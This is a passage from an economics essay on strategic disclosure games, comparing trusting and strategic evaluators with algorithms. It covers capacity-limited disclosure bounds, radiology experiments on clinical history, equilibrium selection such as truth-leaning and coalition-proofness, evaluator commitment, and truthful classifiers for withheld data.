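The top pool's average is at least as high as the collection's, so members of the top pool get at least about α_h. For coin-toss types and any α_h between 1/2 and 1, the largest expected gain is therefore at least about α_h − 1/2, however many covariates there are. The appendix's claim about mixed strategies is false in this range. The same construction works for other bounded types, with a cutoff above the mean in place of type 1, although the gain is generally different.

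### How many agents gain

The collection contains only about 0.2% of all agents when n is 40 and h is 30, and 0.0008% when n is 80 and h is 60. If only its members gained, the result would matter mainly to someone worried about a few badly misjudged people.

The collection consists of the lists that differ from the all-zero list in at most r + 1 places. Any other list would serve equally well as the centre, so counting ones is not essential. Blais and Tan use many such collections, called balls, around random centres to approximate an arbitrary 0/1 function by a set of tests. Each test checks the values of certain covariates, and a list passes if it meets at least one test. In the disclosure game, each test is a disclosure, and the lists that meet it are its possible senders.

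Suppose α_h = 3/4 and there are many randomly placed centres. An agent of type 1 belongs to the combined collection if he lies in at least one ball, and an agent of type 0 belongs only if he lies in the interior of one. Let q be the share of agents who lie in no ball's interior. For large n, the share who lie neither inside nor on the edge of any ball is about q³, because each ball has twice as many lists on its edge as in its interior. The combined collection therefore includes about 1 − q³ of type-1 agents but only 1 − q of type-0 agents.

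Now count the agents who get at least 0.6 in the equilibrium constructed above. Once the pools worth 0.6 or more have left, the remaining members of any such collection must average less than 0.6, or they would have formed another pool of that value. Comparing the surpluses and deficits around 0.6 gives

share of agents with at least 0.6 ≥ ½[(1 − q³) − 1.5(1 − q)].

The number of centres determines q, and the right-hand side reaches its maximum of about 0.10 at q ≈ 0.71. At least a tenth of all agents therefore gain 0.1 or more, in a setting where the gain from a trusting evaluator goes to zero for everyone.

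With a larger capacity, the equilibrium can separate most agents of type 1 from those of type 0. Blais and Tan prove that tests can reproduce any 0/1 function on all but a share ε of the lists, even if each test ignores a share ε/(4 ln(2/ε)) of the covariates. For ε = 0.01, that share is about one covariate in 2,120. If half of all agents have type 1 and everyone must hide that share, then by the same accounting at least 46% of agents get 0.8 or more. This holds even with 212,000 covariates, when every disclosure hides 100 of them and leaves about 10³⁰ lists open. Under the coin-toss prior, a trusting evaluator would learn practically nothing from such a disclosure, but the strategic evaluator learns a lot because low types can't send most of the disclosures that high types choose.

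This also reverses part of the comparison with algorithms. Suppose an agent's payoff is ŷ², so that he benefits on average when evaluations vary more. If an algorithm is given a fixed 90% of the covariates, the variance of its evaluations goes to zero under the coin-toss prior as n grows. In the equilibrium with α_h = 3/4, the variance stays above 0.001, because a tenth of agents get evaluations of at least 0.6 and the mean is 0.5. For large n, the average agent therefore does better with the human evaluator, although she sees fewer covariates. In Iakovlev and Liang's result for a trusting evaluator, the average agent does better with the algorithm once it is given enough covariates.

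This equilibrium requires everyone in it to know f, agree on an enormous plan for who shows what, and randomise with the right probabilities. Universal silence is nearly always an equilibrium of the same game, and which of the two to expect is a separate question.

### Why the limit holds below one half

People in an ordinary conversation can mention far fewer than half of the facts about themselves. The appendix's conclusion is correct in that case, at least for independent types, but it needs a different proof. The proof below again uses coin-toss types and covers every equilibrium, with or without ties.

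The top set X* is always a union of sets of possible senders, so its average must be close to 1/2 if every such union has an average close to 1/2. There are far too many unions for a simple count to prove this. But a union built from many disclosures must also contain many agents, and averages over many agents are rarely far from 1/2.

Suppose we write the union using as few disclosures as possible, say m, each showing exactly h facts. Each disclosure must then cover at least one sender whom none of the others cover, and we call one such sender its private sender.

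Now choose a number k, and pair each disclosure with every possible sender who differs from its private sender in exactly k covariates. Each disclosure hides r covariates, so it has C(r, k) such senders, where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from r. An inequality that Béla Bollobás proved in 1965 limits how often one agent can appear in these pairs. For each disclosure paired with him, consider the h covariates it shows and the k covariates in which its private sender differs from him. These two sets never overlap for the same disclosure, but they always overlap for two different ones. Bollobás's inequality says that there can be at most C(h + k, k) pairs of sets like this. It follows that

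number of agents in the union ≥ m · C(r, k)/C(h + k, k).

When agents can show fewer than half of their covariates, r is greater than h, and a suitable k makes the last fraction grow exponentially with n. The best k is about (r − h)/2. If agents can show 25 of 100 covariates, k = 25 makes the fraction about 416,000, so a union of m disclosures contains at least 416,000m agents.

There are about 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose each disclosure, or e^71.2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that N coin tosses average 0.51 or more is at most e^(−0.0002N). For unions of m disclosures, the probability that any of them reaches 0.51 is therefore at most

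e^(71.2m) · e^(−83.2m) = e^(−12m).

The sum over all values of m is less than one in 100,000. So for nearly every f, no equilibrium with these numbers gives anyone an evaluation of 0.51 or more. The same calculation works for any positive margin as n grows with α_h fixed below 1/2, so the largest expected gain goes to zero.

When α_h is above 1/2, r is smaller than h, and the fraction can no longer grow with n for any useful k. The earlier counterexample applies in this case.

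| Equilibria | α_h below 1/2 | α_h between 1/2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure strategies, continuous types | largest expected gain goes to zero | largest expected gain goes to zero |
| Mixed strategies, coin-toss types | largest expected gain goes to zero | some equilibria keep a gain of at least about α_h − 1/2 |

The two rows above one half differ because of the need for exact ties. A single disclosure that attracts high types also attracts every low type who can send it. If many disclosures have equal payoffs, the low types can split among them so that none gets too many.

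### Gains and losses cancel

The limits above concern the agents who gain most. If the payoff equals the evaluation, the average agent gains exactly zero in every equilibrium, as in the interview. This holds without any assumption about the prior, the capacity or ties.

A small largest gain therefore also limits how many agents can lose heavily. Suppose nobody gains more than ε, and let p be the share of agents who lose δ or more. Their losses add up to at least pδ per head of the population. The other agents' gains add up to at most (1 − p)ε. Since gains and losses cancel, pδ ≤ (1 − p)ε, and so

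p ≤ ε/(ε + δ) ≤ ε/δ.

With 40 covariates, 20 disclosures and types spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected largest gain in a pure-strategy equilibrium is at most 0.0046. On average over f, at most 4.6% of agents can then lose 0.1 or more. The evaluator also learns little in such an equilibrium. Her average squared error would be about 0.083 without any disclosure, and disclosure reduces it by the variance of her evaluations. That variance is at most about half of the expected largest gain, or 0.0023.

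The tie example reaches the first of the two limits on p. Three quarters of agents gain 1/6, and one quarter lose 1/2. With ε = 1/6 and δ = 1/2, the formula gives exactly 1/4.

If the payoff isn't proportional to the evaluation, disclosure can make agents better or worse off as a group. An agent who dislikes risk might have the payoff √ŷ. In the tie example, each agent would then get 0.71 if everyone stayed silent, but the average in the equilibrium with disclosure is 0.61. With the payoff ŷ², disclosure raises the average from 0.25 to 0.33. The same disclosures produce both results because they spread out the evaluations without changing their mean.

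## When the agent knows which facts matter

The limits in the last two sections mostly assume that, before learning f, the agent has no reason to think one nonstandard fact better than another. Real applicants often do have a reason, such as knowing that a good reference helps and a dismissal for theft doesn't. Iakovlev and Liang show that the gain from a trusting evaluator can then persist however many covariates there are. In their examples, one fact has a known effect, a few facts carry all the information, or every fact is known to be good news. A strategic evaluator's effect on the gain depends on how many people can show the same facts.

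### One fact with a known effect

Suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for agents with x₁ = 1 and between −1 and 0 for agents with x₁ = 0. Neither side knows anything more about f, and x₁ is nonstandard. The overall mean is 0. With a trusting evaluator, an agent who shows x₁ = 1 moves his evaluation from 0 to 1/2, while an agent with x₁ = 0 discloses nothing and stays at 0.

A strategic evaluator realises that everyone with x₁ = 1 would show it, so she takes silence about x₁ to mean x₁ = 0 and reports −1/2. Agents with x₁ = 1 keep their whole gain of 1/2, which is offset by the others' loss of 1/2. This is a small-scale case of unravelling. Showing x₁ proves everything anybody knows about an agent's type, though it doesn't prove his exact type.

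The argument would be weaker if both sides knew all of f. The evaluator could then suspect that any agent who showed x₁ = 1 was the worst agent for whom it was true. That agent's type might be barely above 0, so an agent might gain nothing by showing the fact.

Iakovlev and Liang illustrate a known effect with a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and knows that this makes thyroid disease more likely. He wants an accurate diagnosis, so he has no reason to hide where he lived. If the numbers above described patients, learning x₁ would cut the doctor's average squared error from 1/3 to 1/12 for both groups, so neither would be worse off. A doctor who can count on patients to mention such a history can also infer that those who don't mention it lived elsewhere. Those patients can then talk about something else.

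Iakovlev and Liang redefine the value of context so that the evaluator starts with the facts whose effects are known, and the expected gain from the remaining covariates again goes to zero. A strategic evaluator is in nearly the same position without the redefinition, because she learns x₁ whether or not the agent shows it. In effect, x₁ becomes a standard covariate, except that showing it uses up some of the agent's capacity, which the redefined value of context does not account for.

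### A few relevant facts

A job candidate has many characteristics, but perhaps only ten affect how well he would do the job, and an interview has time for all ten. Suppose a fair coin toss sets the type, 0 or 1, for each of the 1,024 combinations of these ten covariates. With a trusting interviewer, a candidate of type 1 shows all ten and gets 1 instead of about 0.5. A candidate of type 0 can also gain, by hiding two of the ten so that the interviewer averages his type with three others. He has 45 pairs to choose from, and the chance that at least one gives him 0.75 is about 95%. The expected gain, averaged over both types, is therefore more than a third.

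If the interviewer reads strategically and knows which ten facts matter, every candidate can prove his exact type, and the classic argument applies in full. Candidates of type 1 still get 1, and candidates of type 0 get 0.

Proposition 2 in *The Value of Context* covers the case where the agent can't show all the relevant facts. Suppose a share α_r of the n covariates is relevant, and the prior is symmetric across these in the same way that the main model's prior is symmetric across all n. If α_r exceeds α_h, the share the agent can show, the expected value of context goes to zero as n grows. For example, if 40 of 100 covariates are relevant and the agent can show 20, the expected gain is at most 0.0036. This is the same as the earlier bound for 40 covariates, because the 60 irrelevant ones don't affect it.

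In Iakovlev and Liang's model, showing an irrelevant covariate can't raise the evaluation if the evaluator takes it at face value, although they suggest in a footnote that it sometimes might. Every list is equally common, so she learns nothing about the relevant covariates from an irrelevant one.

The gain persists only if the agent can show almost all the relevant facts. An agent with 1,000 relevant covariates who can show 980 of them has an expected gain of at most 0.018 under the coin-toss prior. Hiding 20 leaves about a million possible lists, and their average is close to 0.5 whichever 20 he hides.

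When the evaluator is strategic, the relevant measure of capacity is the share of relevant covariates an agent can show. Ordinary conversation seemed too short for the coin-toss equilibria that preserve a large gain. But if 40 of 100 covariates are relevant and agents can show 30, they can show three quarters of the relevant ones, and the equilibrium constructed earlier gives its top pool about 0.74 or more.

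The agent also has to know which values of the facts are good, unless somebody who understands f chooses for him. If he chooses for himself knowing only which ten facts matter, then under the coin-toss prior his choice is as likely to lower a trusting interviewer's evaluation as to raise it, so his expected gain is zero.

Iakovlev and Liang infer that human evaluation suits problems where most of the information is in a few covariates, and algorithms suit problems where the information is spread over many. A problem can move from one group to the other. An algorithm may diagnose a disease from scan features that nobody can describe. If researchers later identify and name those features, a short conversation may be enough to convey them.

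### How fast the evaluations must settle down

Iakovlev and Liang also give a general condition under which the gain disappears, even if the evaluator doesn't update by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the possible functions f, the evaluation after any given disclosure must equal the prior mean, and the variance of that evaluation must shrink faster than the number of sets the agent can choose from grows. They call the second requirement "fast concentration". Roughly, if the agent has a million sets to choose from, the variance of each evaluation must be far below one millionth.

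The proof uses the fact that if K variables have the same mean, their expected maximum exceeds that mean by at most the square root of the sum of their variances. When each variance is much smaller than 1/K, this bound is close to zero, however the variables are related.

The known-effect example fails the first part because showing x₁ = 1 makes the expected evaluation 1/2 instead of 0. The example with ten relevant facts fails the second part. If an interviewer sees all ten, they report the type itself, and its variance doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant covariates.

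Fast concentration is a stricter condition than necessary. Under the coin-toss prior, the gain goes to zero when agents can show any fixed share of their covariates below 100%, but fast concentration holds only if that share is below about 23%. The condition uses only variances, so it allows for occasional extreme evaluations that averages of many coin tosses almost never produce. When extremes are as rare as they are for a normal variable, the gain goes to zero as long as the variance shrinks faster than the logarithm of the number of sets grows.

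### When every fact is known to be good

In another of Iakovlev and Liang's examples, the type is the share of ones in the agent's list multiplied by U, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Everyone knows that ones are good. The covariates reveal nothing about U, so the evaluator can use its average, 1/2. The average share of ones is also 1/2, so her initial estimate of the type is 1/4.

Suppose an agent shows αn ones. A trusting evaluator expects half of the hidden covariates to be ones as well, which makes her estimate of his share α + (1 − α)/2. Her evaluation is half of that, or

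1/4 + α/4.

With 100 covariates and room for 25, the evaluation rises from 0.25 to 0.3125. The gain depends only on α, so it doesn't shrink as n grows.

But almost every agent can show 25 ones, since the average agent has 50 and fewer than one in a million have under 25. If nearly everyone shows them, the evaluator can learn little from it.

How much it means depends on how agents choose which ones to show. Suppose each agent with at least h ones picks h of them at random, and the evaluator sees a particular set H. There are C(n − h, k − h) lists that have k ones in total, including all of H. An agent with k ones picks H with probability 1/C(k, h). The weight she gives to k is therefore

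C(n − h, k − h) / C(k, h) = C(n, k) / C(n, h).

The denominator on the right doesn't depend on k, and C(n, k) is the number of lists with k ones. So her beliefs about k are the same as before the disclosure, except that she can rule out values below h. Agents with more ones are more likely to have all of H, but they are less likely to pick it because they have more ones to choose from, and these two effects cancel exactly. With 100 covariates and 25 disclosures, the evaluation stays at 0.25 to at least six decimal places.

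This is an equilibrium. Every set of 25 ones earns the same, and an agent who shows fewer earns less because the evaluator concludes that he has no more to show.

When agents can show more than half of their covariates, some of the gain remains. If they can show 60 of 100, only about 3% have at least 60 ones, and those agents average 61.4. An agent who shows 60 ones therefore earns 0.307, compared with 0.40 from a trusting evaluator.

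The evaluator might instead expect one particular list. Suppose agents show covariates 1 to 25 if all of them are ones, and otherwise stay silent. Everyone who can show the list does, so the evaluator gives it its full face value of 0.3125. If somebody shows 25 other ones, she can suspect that he has no more ones, which would make him worth 0.125, so nobody gains by showing a different list. Agents who show the expected list get the full gain even though they can show only a quarter of their covariates, which would be impossible under the coin-toss prior for large n. But only about one agent in 34 million can show that list.

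### Open invitations and specific requests

An interviewer who says "tell me your strengths" lets the applicant choose which of his ones to reveal. If she asks about 25 named covariates instead, the applicant can refuse to answer, but she reads each refusal as a zero. An applicant with j ones among the 25 is then worth (j + 37.5)/200 on average, because about half of the other 75 are also ones. Evaluations run from 0.1875 to 0.3125, and most are within 0.025 of the mean.

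| With 100 covariates and room for 25 | Evaluation of a typical agent | Highest evaluation | Share of the variance in ones explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, trusting evaluator | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | almost none |
| Free choice at random, strategic evaluator | 0.25 | 0.25 | almost none |
| One expected list, all 25 or silence | 0.25 | 0.3125 | almost none |
| Answers about 25 named covariates | about 0.25 | 0.3125 | 25% |

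The request helps because it stops an applicant with a poor record from using his time to talk about whatever strengths he has. It needs no rule to enforce it if applicants expect the evaluator to be sceptical of anyone who changes the subject, because answering the question is then their best choice. This is another case of the benefit Fishman and Hagerty found in limiting discretion.

Open invitations work better when weak applicants have nothing to say. Iakovlev and Liang begin their paper with a remark by the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande that a formula may predict well who will go to the cinema next week, but someone who knows that a person has a broken leg will predict better. Few people have a broken leg, and an evaluator with a list of standard questions might not think to ask about one.

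Suppose that half of all applicants have one of 100 unusual circumstances, each equally common, and that any of them makes an applicant worth 1. The rest have none and are worth 0. If each applicant can mention one fact of his choice, those with a circumstance mention it and get 1, and the others get 0, so the evaluator learns what every applicant is worth. If she instead asks about ten named circumstances, she identifies only 5% of applicants and has to give everyone else their average worth, 0.474.

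The evaluator must also recognise a relevant fact when she hears it. Iakovlev and Liang let agents show irrelevant covariates partly because people may not agree on which ones are irrelevant. Suppose one of 100 covariates determines whether the agent is good, with 1 meaning good, and the agent knows which one but the evaluator doesn't. A good agent can show that this covariate is 1. A bad agent can show almost any other covariate that happens to be 1 and present it as equally important. If all the covariates look alike to the evaluator, she gives each agent about a 1/2 chance of being good, so the good agent gains nothing from knowing which covariate matters.

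An open invitation to disclose works only if the evaluator can judge what she hears and weak agents can't match the evidence that strong agents offer, whereas a specific request requires her to know in advance what to ask.

### Clinical history in radiology

Hospitals usually supply context on request. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray may get the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and notes from the treating doctor. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how much this context helps. They asked 227 radiologists to assess past cases with or without the clinical history, and with or without predictions from an algorithm that used only the image.

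In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) explain how a patient's history can change the interpretation of an image. An opaque area on a lung X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, blood, and therefore cancer, becomes more plausible. The cough matters because it affects how to interpret the image, much as x₂ mattered earlier because of how it compared with x₁.

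Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's stated probability of disease with the combined judgement of five chest specialists. Clinical history reduced the average gap by 4.0%. The gap was about 0.22 overall, so the improvement was roughly 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. The specialists had read the history too, so radiologists score better on this measure partly by interpreting it as the specialists did.

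An average this small could still include large benefits in a few cases. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment in which radiologists also read chest X-rays with varying access to clinical history and algorithmic predictions. Without the predictions, clinical history brought radiologists closer to a fully informed benchmark, and it helped most in the cases where its measured value was greatest.

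In both experiments, the researchers decided who saw the history, and no patient selected facts to influence the diagnosis. The results therefore measure the value of context when radiologists don't have to account for selection. They don't show how a radiologist would interpret a patient's choice to mention a cough or leave it out.

The INSEAD experiment shows that a reader can waste good context. When radiologists saw the algorithm's prediction alongside the history, the pattern reversed, and they ended up further from the benchmark in the cases where history should have helped most. A Bayesian reader would also rely less on history after getting better information from the image, but the history lost about 2.6 times as much of its value as a calibrated Bayesian model implied. The radiologists worked as actively as before, but they engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the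 prediction. Only the most skilled groups avoided the loss.

Agarwal and colleagues found no such interaction on average. The benefit of history was statistically indistinguishable with and without the algorithm. Averages can miss a loss concentrated in the cases where context matters most, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Iakovlev and Liang's value of context assumes that the evaluator makes full use of every fact she sees, but whether these radiologists did so depended on what else was on the screen.

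## Which equilibrium to expect, and what a fixed rule changes

A disclosure game can have several equilibria that treat agents very differently. If coin tosses set the types and agents can show three quarters of their covariates, at least a tenth of agents gain 0.1 or more in one equilibrium, while in another everyone stays silent and nobody gains. Predicting the outcome therefore requires a reason to expect one equilibrium over the others. An evaluator who announces a rule in advance, or lets an algorithm apply one, may be able to select the equilibrium herself.

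### Four applicants and two documents

Suppose an applicant may have a diploma, a dismissal letter from an earlier job, both, or neither, and that these four cases are equally common. He can show whatever he has, but he can't prove that he lacks something.

| Applicant has | Type | Evaluation if everyone is silent | Evaluation if diploma owners show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diploma only | 12 | 6 | 8 |
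| Neither | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Diploma and dismissal letter | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Dismissal letter only | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Employer's average squared error | | 14 | 10 |

Both columns of evaluations are equilibria. In the last column, the two diploma owners average 8 and the two silent applicants average 4. Universal silence is an equilibrium if the employer believes that anyone who shows only a diploma is hiding a dismissal letter. She would give him 4, so nobody shows a diploma. Her belief is consistent with the evidence because the applicant with both documents could show only the diploma. Bayes' rule does not rule it out because nobody shows a diploma in this equilibrium. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, give an example with the same structure and find such a belief hard to justify.

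The intuitive criterion, one of the most widely used tests for beliefs of this kind, doesn't rule it out. As Zeng (2025) explains in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, the test first identifies the agents who could gain from an unexpected message if the evaluator drew the most favourable conclusion, and then assumes that only those agents would send it. The most favourable conclusion from a diploma is 12, so both diploma owners could gain by showing it. The employer may therefore still assume that she faces the worse of the two.

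### A slight advantage for the whole truth

Hart and colleagues choose between equilibria by giving the truth a very small advantage. They change the game so that an agent gets a tiny bonus for showing everything he has, and has a tiny chance of doing so anyway, perhaps by attaching the wrong file. An equilibrium of the original game is truth-leaning if it is a limit of equilibria of the changed games as the bonuses and chances shrink to zero. In practice this amounts to two conditions:

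- If showing everything earns an agent as much as anything else he could do, he shows everything.
- If the evaluator sees a disclosure that nobody makes in equilibrium, she believes that it is everything the agent has.

Universal silence fails the second condition. An employer who unexpectedly saw a diploma would assume that its owner had no dismissal letter and give him 12, so he would show it. The other equilibrium meets the condition. The employer would give 2 to an applicant who showed only a dismissal letter and 4 to one who showed both documents, so either applicant with a dismissal letter does better by hiding it.

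Truth-leaning therefore doesn't make everyone honest. Hart and colleagues prove that agents who reveal everything get at most their type, while those who hide something get more than theirs. In the table, the applicant with only a diploma gets 8 instead of 12 because another applicant imitates him. They also note that the equilibria earlier researchers selected, for various reasons, in models such as Dye's all give the same outcomes as truth-leaning ones.

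### Deviations that a group can announce

An equilibrium fails the coalition-proof test, which Gieczewski and Titova published in October 2026, if some group of agents could announce a new plan of disclosure and, once the evaluator believed it, every member would get the same higher evaluation. The announcement must also be credible, so anyone outside the group who would gain by joining must lack the evidence to do so.

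The two diploma owners can break the equilibrium in which everyone stays silent in this way. If they announce they will show their diplomas, each gets 8 instead of 6, and nobody else has a diploma to show. No group can improve on the other equilibrium. The diploma owners already get the highest evaluation any group could reach, and the applicant with neither document can't separate himself from the one who hides a dismissal letter.

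The test also selects between the two equilibria in the interview, one where mentioning climbing brings the highest payoff and one where mentioning reading does. In the climbing equilibrium, an applicant gets 7 for mentioning climbing and 6 for mentioning reading. The test rules this equilibrium out because the two applicants who read can announce that both will mention reading, and each then gets 8. Older tests of this kind would not rule it out, because they apply only to disclosures that nobody makes in equilibrium, and one applicant already mentions reading.

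Gieczewski and Titova prove that a greedy procedure, which repeatedly sets aside the group with the highest evaluation that equilibrium allows, finds every coalition-proof equilibrium. When agents want a higher conditional mean, this is the procedure that produced the top pool under the coin-toss prior, and a coalition-proof equilibrium always exists, with or without a capacity limit. If agents can show more than half of their covariates, every coalition-proof equilibrium gives its top pool at least about α_h, so coalition-proofness rules out universal silence and leaves equilibria with large gains. If they can show less than half, the choice of equilibrium matters little for large n, because no equilibrium gives anyone a large gain.

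Whether real agents would form these groups is less certain. Two diploma owners can easily explain their plan, but the plan behind the coin-toss equilibrium is so large that it would be hard to announce, and universal silence needs no plan.

Much of the literature selects the equilibrium that is best for the evaluator. Gieczewski and Titova show that this can be implausible when the evaluator chooses among actions instead of reporting a mean. In one example, an incumbent politician who only wants to be re-elected knows which of two challengers would serve a voter better. Each challenger is equally likely to be the better one. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from the incumbent. If he says nothing, she should keep him. But in the equilibrium that is best for her, she learns who is better and votes the incumbent out. This equilibrium exists only because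 she treats silence as strong evidence for a particular challenger, although the incumbent has the same reason to be silent whichever is better. The coalition-proof test leaves only the equilibrium in which he stays silent and keeps his job.

Zeng compares whole equilibria instead, in response to the economist Joseph Stiglitz's objection that if an unexpected disclosure gets a new meaning, the expected ones should too. For example, once diploma owners stop being silent, the evaluator should no longer give silence a 6. Zeng checks whether the agents who send a message in one equilibrium prefer that equilibrium to another, or would prefer it once others had switched. This test also favours the diploma equilibrium over the silent one, since both diploma owners prefer it and would keep their 8 even if everybody else switched back.

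### What agents can reach with rich evidence

The choice of equilibrium matters even more when agents can prove any true statement about their type, such as that it is above 0.2. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) ask when such an agent can do as well as if he had committed to an information policy before learning his type. In their model, the evaluator chooses from a finite list of actions.

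For example, suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an employer hires anyone whose expected type is at least 0.6. If every applicant revealed his type, she would hire 40% of them. But if everyone above 0.2 proves only that his type is above 0.2, their average is 0.6 and she hires them all. That is 80% of applicants, the most that any information policy could get hired. Applicants above 0.6 lose nothing by being grouped with weaker ones, because they are hired either way.

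Titova and Zhang prove that an agent can reach his commitment payoff exactly when some best policy leads to a definite action for each type and leaves no type worse off than if he revealed himself. The first condition can fail if there are only a few types. Suppose 30% of applicants are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The best policy gives the same label to all the good applicants and two sevenths of the bad ones, which makes the average exactly 0.6, enough to get half of all applicants hired. Without commitment, every bad applicant would want that label, and the average would fall to 0.3. The employer then hires only the 30% who can prove they are good.

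Ali and colleagues study a buyer who can prove how much he values a good, and who can come close to any payoff that an information policy allows. They assume that an agent never gains by revealing his type exactly, that every disclosure has a worst possible sender whom the evaluator can suspect, and that types and payoffs vary continuously. Truth-leaning leaves only the efficient outcomes, but it barely restricts how the buyer and seller divide the gains. Likewise, people could be better or worse off if they are allowed to show insurers their genetic test results, depending on the equilibrium. In 2008, Congress barred US health insurers from basing their contracts on such results.

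An agent who produces his own evidence can also do well without commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), a company runs tests in private and shows only the results it likes. Its product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer buys if she thinks the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. With commitment, the company's best test is one that every good product and a third of bad ones pass. Without commitment, suppose the company can always run one test, and each further test is possible with probability 1/2. It then uses a stricter test that only a fifth of bad products pass, repeats it as often as it can, and shows a pass if it gets one. Over all these attempts, a third of bad products pass at least once, the same share as with commitment, so a pass still raises the customer's estimate to 3/4.

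Their definition of equilibrium places few restrictions on what the customer may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Dai and colleagues used a stricter definition. In their model, a drug company runs a public trial first, and it could lose from being able to run secret trials.

### What the evaluator gains by committing

An evaluator could also commit to a rule by announcing what she will give for each disclosure and keeping to it, even if she later regrets it. Hart and colleagues prove that in a class of models they call evidence games, every truth-leaning equilibrium has the same outcome as the best rule she could announce, so committing gains her nothing over those equilibria.

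The employer with the four applicants would like to give the one with only a diploma more than 8. But if she promised 10 for a diploma, the applicant who also has a dismissal letter would claim the 10 too. Her squared error would fall from 16 to 4 for the first applicant and rise from 16 to 36 for the second. Rewarding people for showing a dismissal letter would not help either. The applicant with both documents would show his only if she paid him at least the 8 he gets by hiding it, and she wants to see the letter only so that she can pay him less.

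The theorem requires the following conditions:

- Every agent wants a higher evaluation, whatever his type.
- Whatever the evaluator believes, her expected payoff rises up to one best evaluation and falls after it, as it does with squared error.
- Every agent can show all his evidence.
- If one agent can imitate a second, and the second can imitate a third, then the first can imitate the third.

Hart and colleagues give examples in which commitment helps when one of these conditions fails. In one, a dean sets salaries for two equally common types of professor. The first is worth 60, has no evidence, and wants the highest possible salary. The second is worth 30, has a rejection letter, and wants a salary close to 50. Without commitment, both stay silent and the dean pays each of them 45. But if she promises 75 for silence and 30 for a rejection letter, the weaker professor shows his letter,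 because 30 is closer to 50 than 75. She is then off by 15 for one type instead of both. The promise has to be binding because she would otherwise want to pay the silent professor only 60.

In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) extend the result to several agents, such as university departments each trying to persuade a dean to give it her one vacant post. The dean can't improve on the best equilibrium by committing to a rule or by using a lottery. They also allow different types of the same agent to want opposite things, as when some employees want a task and others want to avoid it.

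Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against him. This rule commits them to ignoring what silence reveals, and the theorem implies that this can't make verdicts more accurate. In the employment example, an employer who had to evaluate silent applicants at the overall average of 6 would have an average squared error of 12 instead of 10. The right to silence may still serve purposes other than accuracy, such as protecting suspects from pressure.

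### When nobody can show everything

A capacity limit breaks the third condition. In the interview, no applicant can show both covariates, so nobody can tell the whole truth, and truth-leaning can't be used to choose between the two equilibria. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume normality, which a capacity limit also violates.

Some equilibrium still gives a capacity-limited evaluator as much as the best fixed rule would. This weaker result follows from research on persuasion games. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), a listener can check only one of two facts before she accepts or rejects a request. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) give each type its own set of available statements, which allows for a capacity limit. They prove that the best rule needs no randomisation and that the listener would want to follow it even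 if nothing bound her to it. Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, extends this beyond yes-or-no decisions, provided that the listener's payoff is suitably concave, as it is for squared error. There may also be worse equilibria, and neither of the two tests reliably excludes them.

Suppose four pianists are equally likely to audition, and each has time for one piece. One plays both classical music and blues, two play only classical music, and one plays only blues.

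| Pianist | Type | Everyone silent | Versatile pianist plays classical | Versatile pianist plays blues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both styles | 10 | 6.75 | 7.33 | 7.50 |
| Classical only (two) | 6 | 6.75 | 7.33 | 6 |
| Blues only | 5 | 6.75 | 5 | 7.50 |
| Average squared error | | 3.69 | 2.67 | 3.13 |

All three outcomes are equilibria and meet the two truth-leaning conditions. If everyone is expected to be silent but somebody plays a classical piece, the evaluator assumes that he plays nothing else and gives him 6, which is less than 6.75. The versatile pianist can't correct her because he has no time for another piece.

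The coalition-proof test selects the blues equilibrium, since 7.50 is the highest evaluation that any group can reach, but the evaluator's error is smaller in the classical equilibrium. Gieczewski and Titova prove that truth-leaning equilibria, which are best for the evaluator, also pass their test, but their proof covers only evidence games. With a capacity limit, as in the pianist example, the equilibrium that passes the test may not be the best one for the evaluator.

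The evaluator can now gain by committing to a rule. If she announces that classical music earns 7.33 and blues 5, the versatile pianist plays classical music, and the evaluator has no reason to regret the rule afterwards. The rule helps her by selecting the equilibrium. Once she is bound by it, the two pianists who play blues can't change their evaluations by announcing a different plan.

### Classifiers that remove the reason to withhold

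An algorithm with a published formula is a fixed rule of this kind. Iakovlev and Liang's algorithm takes the same inputs from everyone, so nobody can withhold anything from it. Many real classifiers accept incomplete data, though, so an applicant can choose what to leave out. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues design classifiers for this situation in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2021).

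American college applicants, for example, may have taken the SAT, the ACT or both. A college can't tell whether an applicant with one score hid the other or never took the test. If everyone had taken both, the college could reject incomplete applications.

Suppose 100 applicants took only the ACT and scored high, and the college should admit 70 of them. Another 200 scored high on the ACT but low on the SAT, and it should admit 60 of them. A classifier trained on complete records would admit the first group and reject the second, and the college would expect 90 mistakes. But once applicants know the rule, those with low SAT scores withhold them. The college then admits everyone and makes 170 mistakes. The best rule for these applicants is to reject both groups, which causes 130 mistakes. The classifier therefore affects which data are missing, so the college can't treat the gaps as a fixed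 feature of its data.

A classifier is truthful if withholding information never helps an applicant. This means that whenever it accepts an application, it also accepts every fuller application that an applicant could have cut down to that one. Krishnaswamy and colleagues note that nothing is lost by considering only truthful classifiers, because for any other classifier there is a truthful one that gives each applicant the best result he could have got by choosing what to withhold. They propose three methods for building a truthful classifier.

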